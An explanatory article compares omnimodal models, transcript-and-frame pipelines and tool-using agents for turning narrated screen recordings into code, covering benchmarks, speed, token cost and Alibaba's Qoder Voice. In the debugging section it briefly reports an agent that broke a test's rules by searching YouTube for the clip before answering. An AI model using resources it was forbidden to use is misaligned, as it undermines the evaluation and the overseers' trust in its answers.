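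The 27-billion-parameter model went through only the first stage but still beat the fixed pipeline on all four benchmarks. A 9-billion-parameter model went through both stages, and its LVOmniBench score rose to 53, compared with the pipeline's 33. Some of the training questions came from a companion dataset to OmniGAIA, so the gains on that benchmark may overstate how well the training works on unfamiliar tasks.

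Agents did much worse when they had to produce finished media. The same study included 50 practical jobs, such as cutting highlights from a football broadcast, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed 24% of them. The researchers didn't test omnimodal models on these jobs.

### Speed and cost

Decrypt, a technology news site, informally compared the speed of Qwen3.5-Omni and ChatGPT 5.4 on one short clip. Qwen3.5-Omni analysed it in about a minute, while ChatGPT, which used separate tools, took nine. One clip can't show how large the difference usually is. The times also depended on how busy each company's servers were, how long each model reasoned and which tools ChatGPT chose. The test didn't measure how long either system would take to write a program.

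Agents are still likely to be slower, because they work in many steps. On OmniGAIA, Chen and colleagues counted about 25 tool calls per question for GPT-5.4 at its lowest reasoning setting and 41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If each call took five seconds, the calls alone would take two to three and a half minutes. A fixed pipeline needs far fewer steps, so its speed should be much closer to the omnimodal model's.

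Agents used fewer tokens than the omnimodal models on average across the four benchmarks because they processed only the parts of a recording they needed. A pipeline can save tokens in the same way. For the timer, three frames at the same picture quality and a 150-word transcript would take about 2,000 tokens, compared with roughly 36,000 for the whole video. But the whole video would cost only about 0.03 yuan at Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's lowest price, so cost is a weak reason to avoid direct input for short clips. Cost matters more when processing thousands of long recordings.

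### What voice coding products do

Alibaba separated listening from coding in a later product. In late July 2026, ITBear's *阿里Qoder推出Qoder Voice* reported that Qoder, Alibaba's AI coding tool, had gained a voice mode called Qoder Voice. The mode uses Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, from a family of models that Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio real-time voice model* describes as turning live audio into speech and text.

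The speech model hands the coding to a separate agent. According to Qoder's documentation, the voice layer answers simple questions itself. When a request involves reading code or running commands, it passes one complete request to a "backend Agent", which does the work. The user can keep talking while the agent works. The system queues ordinary follow-ups, but stops the current work if the user clearly changes direction.

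Qoder Voice can also read the image and text of the front window when the user says "this" or "my screen", but only on a Mac. Its documentation doesn't describe continuous video, so the tool would probably miss a gesture such as tracing a path with the cursor.

CodeKK's *qwen audio agent* describes a voice front end that makes the same division and lets developers choose the agent behind it, with options including Qwen Code, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Qoder. Developers can therefore switch to a better coding agent without retraining the speech model. This is a practical advantage over a single omnimodal model, where the coding ability can't be replaced separately from the listening ability.

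### Finding the cause of a mistake

If the finished timer has the countdown on the wrong button, a developer using a pipeline can read the transcript and check the frames that the coding model received. If both are right, the coding model made the mistake. An agent leaves a longer record, with every command and result. In the campus tour example, the agent's first speech recogniser failed, but the agent later installed Whisper and got the right answer. The record shows that before installing Whisper it broke the rules by looking for the clip on YouTube, which the answer alone would not reveal.

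When the model writes code in one pass, the developer has no intermediate text to inspect and can't tell whether the model misheard the speaker, matched the words to the wrong gesture, or understood everything and wrote faulty code. Asking the model to first write out the instructions as it understood them largely solves this problem, because a person can check them before any model writes code. Results from Han and colleagues suggest that this would also improve the code when using Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with a strong coding model.

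### When direct input should matter most

Direct input should matter most when the words depend on what is happening at that moment, as in "swap these two, then make this match that", and least when the speaker names everything, as in "make the blue start button larger". Of the 918 recordings in Omni2Web, 481 were hard to follow without sound or video. A model given only the transcript and page code identified fewer than a fifth of the targets in these recordings. On them, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus led Claude Opus 5 by 2.7 points in the accuracy of its instructions, which is a small lead but, as expected, larger than its 0.2-point lead overall.

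Other good candidates are requests that use sound itself, such as "make the alarm sound like this" followed by a hummed tune, or that show a movement the page should copy. The case is less clear for very quick gestures, because at two frames a second Qwen3.5-Omni can miss a tap entirely, while an agent could extract every frame from that second of video.

Han and colleagues didn't test an agent that chose its own tools, so nobody has yet compared all three approaches on the same narrated requests. A fair test would use the same coding model throughout and change only how it learned what the speaker wanted:

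- an omnimodal model watches the recording and writes instructions
- a pipeline supplies a machine transcript and frames, both with timestamps
- an agent gets the recording and extracts what it needs

The testers should also have the omnimodal model write the code itself, to measure how much faster and how much less accurate one-pass coding is. They should report results separately for requests that name things clearly, requests that rely on pointing, and requests where tone or movement matters, because an average could hide the cases where direct input helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60%, they would need about 385 requests of each kind for each approach, or fewer if every approach handled the same requests.
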